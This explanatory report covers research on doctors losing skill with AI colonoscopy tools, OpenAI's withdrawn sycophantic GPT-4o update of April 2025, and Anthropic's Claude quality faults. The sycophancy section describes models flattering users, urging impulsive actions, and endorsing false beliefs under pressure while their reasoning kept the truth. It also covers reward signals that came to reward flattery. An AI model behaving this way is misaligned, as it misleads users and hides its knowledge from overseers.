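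All four clinics introduced the software, so the study has no comparison group. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), a large American study that did have one, reports that the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received detection software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. But those figures don't show how doctors who had the software performed when they worked without it, so they cannot settle whether the Polish doctors lost skill.

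Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that tired doctors may explain the Polish result. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before the clinics introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. These figures exclude screening colonoscopies. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the freed appointments with patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, which weakens Osmani's objection.

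The suspension may have affected the comparison in another way, however, because patients from a waiting list may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas to find. The statistical adjustment could not fully account for this, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before the software arrived and 40% afterwards. The measured differences between the patients do not explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

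Critics also argue that if the doctors had really lost skill, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas should have fallen significantly, and neither did (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). However, adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21% fall in the ADR. The fall in adenomas per colonoscopy narrowly missed statistical significance because the count varies more from patient to patient.

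The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did stay level, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is mildly reassuring for patients, but it cannot rule out a loss of skill, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval allows for a fall of nearly half.

In those three months, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of the 734 patients they examined with the AI on, or 25.3%. Before the AI was introduced, they had found them in 28.4% of patients. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors had still been searching as well as before, their rate with the AI should have been about 34%. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

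So whatever lowered detection seems to have done so both on days with the software and on days without it. A different mix of patients could explain this. Doctors could also have been searching less carefully all the time, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials to do so.

### Lost skill or less attention

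Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill and only paid less attention. If so, they could perform well again as soon as they had a reason to, which they couldn't do if they had lost the skill.

Forgetting seems unlikely here. The doctors had decades of experience, the study ended about three months after the software arrived, and they did nearly half their diagnostic colonoscopies in that time without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clearer case of forgetting, in which accountants had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

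Budzyń and colleagues think the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused. In an interview with The Hospitalist, they called the result "a genuine change in behavior". They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching the bowel systematically. A doctor who picks up that habit while using AI may well keep it when working without it.

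*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, another letter, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offers a more favourable explanation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills it needs when the automation is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable view of how clinics might use AI, but the Polish data show no sign that the doctors improved at anything else.

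### Three years in Japan

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same endoscopists, 53 according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked both with and without AI throughout.

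The researchers used propensity score matching to make the two groups of patients comparable. They estimated from each patient's characteristics how likely that patient was to end up in a room with AI, then paired patients with similar estimates. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

They tracked performance with cumulative sums. In its simplest form, this method keeps a running total of how far a doctor is ahead of or behind a target. With a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients ends at 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = +5, because that is five more patients than the target of 25. When the total is plotted, a line that keeps rising means the doctor is beating the target, and a line that turns downwards is an early sign of trouble.

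Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before the AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline, and suggest that the better endoscopists may have learned something from the AI.

This is the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they started highest. Regression to the mean may explain part of that pattern, because a clinic with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. It cannot explain the whole fall, because the rate dropped at all four clinics.

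The length of the Japanese study also has a drawback: doctors may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the results but notes that they come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

The matching may also have left differences between the patients. Henry and East note that doctors in the rooms without AI found more invasive cancers, 31 compared with 16, and suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in some way the study had not measured. Okumura's explanation seems more likely, but then the patients may also have differed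 in their adenomas.

### After the software is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In the trial, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

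The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small lasting loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely.

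The seven inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. When they later worked without it, they were at 36.3%, but by then their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The gain over 31.9% disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences, so the beginners had done better while using AI but had not learned much from it.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
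|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked without AI | On days when it was off | In rooms that didn't have it | After they had stopped using it |
| Measure | ADR over three months | Trend in ADR over three years | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided performance | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Improved or held steady | No significant change |

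Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it might have missed a decline like the Polish one. The Polish decline may also have come from a change in patients rather than from the use of AI.

### People who learn with AI from the start

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. Calafiore reports that an editorial on the American study warned that the software could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it.

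The evidence from colonoscopy suggests instead that training with AI improves later performance without it. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each did after training. The AI-trained group had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

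Despite the 6,000 patients, this result is weak because it compares only two groups of three trainees, who were not randomly assigned. One naturally gifted endoscopist could produce most of the difference. Orzeszko and colleagues note that ADRs among trainees range from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five percentage points between such small groups is not surprising.

A randomised trial in programming, described by Lenharo, was less encouraging. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer.

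How people use AI may matter more than whether they have it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked. This might also explain the trainees' results, because a trainee who sees a box on the colonoscopy screen still has to steer the camera, expose the folds and judge what is in the box, whereas a coding assistant can produce a finished answer.

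### Ways to keep the skill

Detecting lesions without AI remains a useful skill even if the software is usually better, because it is also how a clinic finds out what the software misses. Other colonoscopy skills may stop being worth keeping, as some surgical skills have. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but says that fifteen or twenty years later they don't need to.

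The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees. Neither letter includes a test of this idea. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their detection may have fallen anyway. The Japanese doctors had a similar arrangement, and their detection stayed steady. If attention is the problem, switching the AI off may not be enough unless doctors also have a reason to search harder.

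Van de Sande and colleagues also want clinics to measure performance with and without AI separately. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single endoscopist would take about 330 unaided examinations, by the formula used earlier for the audit of expense claims. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist did 34 after the software was introduced. A clinic can get an answer much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it won't learn which of them needs help.

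Testing each doctor on recorded videos with known adenomas would give a quicker answer. But people try harder when they know someone is testing them, so a video test can show whether a doctor still has the skill but not whether the doctor uses it in routine work. A doctor who does well on the videos but badly on ordinary days without AI probably has a problem with attention.

Measuring both rates also helps a clinic check the software. If detection falls on days with AI but stays level on days without it, the cause is probably the software or how doctors use it. If both rates fall, the patients may have changed, or the doctors may be searching less carefully on all days.

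Doctors can also practise on the errors that AI is known to make. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest teaching trainees about serrated polyps, which can be hard to see and which detection software does little to help doctors find. Calafiore's report supports the choice, since the software in the American study did not increase detection of these polyps. Nobody seems to have tested whether such lessons help endoscopists, and in the Pakistani trial a general course on AI did not make physicians reliable at catching its mistakes.

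Outside medicine, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people judge how much of their thinking to leave to an AI assistant. People who received it handed over less of the work, and on a later test without AI they did about as well as people who had never had the assistant. The feedback therefore seems to have prevented a loss of skill without adding a benefit. It is unknown whether it would work for endoscopists, who are treating patients and have years of established habits.

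Some hospitals control which AI tools junior doctors get. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This is sensible given how little anyone knows, but a hospital would have to track how its trainees perform without AI to find out whether it had chosen well. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

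## OpenAI's flattering chatbot update of April 2025

People who oversee an AI can notice a fault without having the power to stop it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but the company went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it.

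The fault was sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to fit its replies to what users believe or want to hear, at the expense of what is true or good for them. It counts as misalignment because OpenAI did not intend it and already discouraged it in the rules for its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, says that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

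*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports much that OpenAI left out. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In one example, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### From release to rollback

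| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the new update, known internally as HH |
| 25–27 April | Users complain of absurd flattery while OpenAI monitors early use |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
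| 28 April | The rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes the fuller one |

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, which was itself sycophantic, and report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead identifies it as a version from November 2024. The first account seems more likely, because OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which it would hardly have needed to do if that model had not been sycophantic.

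### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal replies. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such questions as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum:

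R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for approval, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

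OpenAI tested many adjustments separately before combining them, so it could miss harm that appeared only in combination. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2, and two engineers each propose moving another 0.1 of the weight to it. Each change passes when tested alone, but together they make the model a flatterer. OpenAI writes that each of the main changes, which also concerned memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial individually. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no weights. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

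### What the company knew before the launch

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new version | They preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily |
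| Expert testing, or "vibe check" | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none.

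The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

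If the newspaper is right, the testers had identified the fault, and OpenAI's description of "subjective flags" understates what they found. A complaint that specific can become a test within a day or so. Someone could have given the old and new versions fifty terrible business ideas and counted how many each one praised. Neither account mentions such a comparison.

OpenAI chose to rely on good metrics rather than the opinion of some of its experts, a decision it called "the wrong call" a week after the launch.

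### Why user approval could not reveal the fault

A user's rating of a reply depends on both its quality and how pleasant it is to read. Flattery makes replies more pleasant, so ratings can rise while quality falls. A trial with more users would only have measured that rise more precisely. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings in its trial, so the good result partly reflected that training.

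ChatGPT's users, like bank staff who gain from a lenient model, had little reason to complain about results that pleased them. In March, before HH was released, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman received puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had. The emails were among the first signs of trouble, but their senders would have counted as very happy customers on an approval metric.

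Experiments give some support to this explanation. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In rare cases, the AI undermined people's ability to make decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

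But users do not always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and sharing money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The ordinary chatbot already tended to side with the user, so people may like some flattery but dislike more than that. If so, user approval can be used to detect flattery that annoys people, but not flattery they enjoy.

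This may help explain why the public complained about a version that the trial users had preferred. An average can rise even if a vocal minority hates the change, and a thumbs-up for one reply doesn't measure how users feel after a weekend of constant praise. People could also compare replies online, and a compliment means much less to someone who has just read that ChatGPT praises everybody.

One user tested the chatbot by submitting an idea they already knew was bad, a soggy cereal cafe. This was a better method than asking people whether the output pleased them, because it tested the output against a known flaw, as an audit with planted errors does.

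Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and the list does not establish how many crises ChatGPT caused. The cases do show that some of the people most at risk were returning every day, which OpenAI's metrics counted as success.

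### Can a bad feeling block a release?

If a company held back every update that made someone uneasy, it might never release anything. Testers disagree, people often dislike a change just because it is new, and engineers cannot work out what to fix from "slightly off". There is also some hindsight in this story, since HH is famous because the doubters were right. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

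As an invented example, suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only 8 of their 35 objections (23%) will be right.

The sceptics are right that, on these numbers, most uneasy feelings are false alarms. But blocking all 35 updates would still do more good than harm if a bad release does more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much harm as a needless delay. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time. A delay of a week or two would have made them wait for some improvements in science and coding, which seems a small sacrifice to keep a chatbot from urging people into impulsive decisions.

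The company also had the less disruptive option of treating testers' unease as a reason to investigate. Suppose a follow-up test confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. About seven faulty updates and three sound ones would then remain blocked, so nearly three-quarters of the blocks would be justified. This works only if someone asks the testers exactly what bothers them and has time to build the test before launch.

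Experts can also get used to a fault. The team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper mentions an objection to GG, a version released a month earlier that also flattered users, though less. If each version is only a little more flattering than the last, a tester who compares it with the previous one may never sense a problem. Comparing each candidate with a much older version would help. OpenAI could also record its testers' opinions before each launch and check them against what happened later, much as banks did with overrides, to learn how much weight to give the testers' unease.

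### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), who had found the first explanation "relatively thin", compared this second one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second explanation left open who could block a release on qualitative grounds and how many uneasy testers that would take.

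With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began to train directly against sycophancy by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward signal. It reported large falls in sycophancy both on fixed prompts and in live use. The score gives training a standard other than users' approval, but a model can also learn to tailor its replies to an automated grader, so the company still needs people to check the grader.

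Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so OpenAI still had the incentive that had favoured HH.

OpenAI now documents its updates better. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for incremental updates, including two from October 2026. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced an August update, promised "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". The accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it includes tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model.

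In a decision similar to the one in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a warning sign from one of those tests, because the live data looked good. On deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new one. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The evidence was better this time, since the trials counted bad replies instead of measuring whether users were pleased. OpenAI also published the unfavourable number.

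### Current models still flatter

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. For each of 30 decisions, they wrote two opening messages from users who leaned in opposite directions. This can reveal sycophancy without anyone knowing the right decision, because a sycophantic model favours whichever side the user is on. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024.

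The effect on people's decisions was smaller than most experts had predicted. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who used the ordinary one moved away from their initial leaning on average, perhaps because they discounted the flattery and still learned something. The study covered only economic choices. An agreeable chatbot may do more damage when a user has delusions or is quarrelling with a partner.

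Models also become more compliant when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a mistaken user who never gives in, and counted how often each model ended up endorsing the user's false belief or stereotype.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
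| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model failed to give the correct position at the start. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so this is a stress test and not an estimate of everyday flattery. It still shows that a short test can mislead, because GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed no stereotypes within five turns but a fifth of them within 25.

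When Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position as the model gave in. DeepSeek's model, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although it had reasoned that agreeing would be a lie. An overseer who reads only the replies would think the model didn't know the correct answer.

Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. One of the classifier's criteria was whether praise was proportional to the merit of an idea, which does not depend on the user's satisfaction. Anthropic then used the findings in training and halved the rate for relationship advice between two versions of its Opus model.

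But developers can overcorrect. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A chatbot that disparages every idea would get a perfect score on a test that only counts undeserved praise, so testers also need to include good ideas and check that the model recognises them as good.

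## Claude's quality problems of 2025 and 2026

Many ChatGPT users enjoyed the fault in the April 2025 update, so their ratings could not reveal it. Over the following year, programmers who used Anthropic's Claude had reason to complain, because their code got worse. Twice, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic confirmed that they were right. Both Claude episodes were cases of quality loss, in which the models stayed the same but faults and changes in the software around them made their output worse.

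Anthropic published a review each time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) covers the servers that run Claude, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Only Anthropic could have collected most of the figures in these reviews.

### Three server faults in August 2025

Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes, and the faults affected them differently.

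| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Lost tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

(The review has both dates for the start of the lost-token fault. An earlier status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, has 26 August, and puts the end at 5 September.)

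Claude runs on many servers, and routing software decides which one handles each request. In August Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window of one million tokens, meaning the model could take into account that many words or parts of words at once. From 5 August the software mistakenly sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse replies. On 29 August a routine change to how requests were spread across servers caused many more to go there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

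About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect that many people because each of them sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁵) of being affected at least once. In practice, the errors came in clusters because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so one programmer could get bad replies all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

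The corrupted output came from a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. According to Anthropic's first notice, quoted in Willison (2025), the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 went on producing corrupted output for about five days after that, so Anthropic had probably not yet realised that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

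The lost-token fault was harder to find. Before sampling, Claude's software discards very unlikely tokens, which requires identifying the likely ones. A fast approximate method for this step sometimes lost the most likely token. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "a" 3% and "located" 2%. If the software loses "Paris", the model writes "a" 60% of the time and "located" 40%.

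Anthropic had seen a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between calculations at different levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the August change there as a precaution.

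### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and it releases changes to a small group of users first. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the finished program will miss nonsense that the model wrote and then corrected.

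Average scores also hid the misrouting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sonnet 4 solves 60% of test tasks on the right server and 40% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls to 59.84%. Detecting that fall would take about 580,000 tasks, by the formula used earlier for the audit of expense claims. With 16% misrouted, the average falls to 56.8%, and about 1,460 tasks are enough. Even then, the test requests have to pass through the same routing software as users' requests, because a test sent straight to a healthy server would miss the fault.

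Users began to report worse replies in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. By then all three faults were active, with different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance. An event log like the one the OCC recommended to banks, set beside a daily count of complaints, might have helped Anthropic see the connection.

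Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work further. They limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules are good, but because of them engineers often could not look at the replies people were complaining about.

The users had established that Claude's output had got worse, but they couldn't tell which of several recent changes was responsible. Some suspected Anthropic of weakening its models to save computing power at busy times, which the company denied. To find the cause, engineers had to reproduce a failure and then show that it disappeared when they undid a change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its status notice for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

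Some complaints are much more useful than others for finding a fault. A Thai word in an English reply points to the step that selects tokens, whereas "Claude seems stupid today" fits all three faults. Anthropic removed the corrupted output within eight days but took 30 days to deploy a fix for the misrouting. The visible symptom must have helped, though there may be other reasons for the difference.

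### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The changes that led to the 2026 complaints were all in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, manages its conversation history and runs its tools. They did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the models.

| Change | In force | What users noticed |
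|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It was forgetful and repetitive, and usage limits ran out sooner |
| Limit on length | 16 to 20 April | It wrote worse code |

A model usually gives better answers if it reasons for longer first. Claude Code lets users choose how much effort the model puts in, and Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen. In the company's tests, the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog in the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and after more complaints the company restored the old default. Benchmarks could not resolve the disagreement between the company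 and its customers about how much quality to give up for speed.

Claude's reasoning was deleted because of a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. From 26 March, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

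Anthropic believes that the same bug used up people's allowances. Each deletion prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, so requests used more of the allowance. VentureBeat (2026) reports that on the same day, 26 March, Anthropic announced that allowances would run out faster at peak hours on weekdays. Users who hit their limits early therefore had an official explanation that was true but incomplete.

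The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code daily. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

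### Did the remedies of 2025 work?

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on the system that serves users, and to build tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy.

The second episode only partly tests these promises, because the trouble was in a different part of the product. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected. It could hardly have done that in August 2025, so its server checks had probably improved. But customers care whether the product works, and by that standard the remedies were too narrow. A server test is unlikely to include resuming a programming session that has been idle for an hour. Users again raised the alarm, in early March, and at first neither the evaluations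 nor the staff's own use of the program reproduced the problems.

The length limit was removed after four days, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The checks before release had missed the problem, and the evaluation that caught it was part of an investigation that complaints had already started.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. This addresses one reason employees missed the deleted reasoning, though they may still work differently from customers. The company also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to hold any change that might reduce intelligence for a waiting period before releasing it gradually. It opened a dedicated X account for updates and said it would post the same updates on GitHub.

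LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident rather than a detailed explanation weeks later. That seems right, because Anthropic could have said it was investigating before it knew the cause, and users could have checked Claude's work more carefully in the meantime.

### How far to trust complaints

Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded from the April review that the complaints were based on real problems. Eight months earlier, Willison had called the first incident notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

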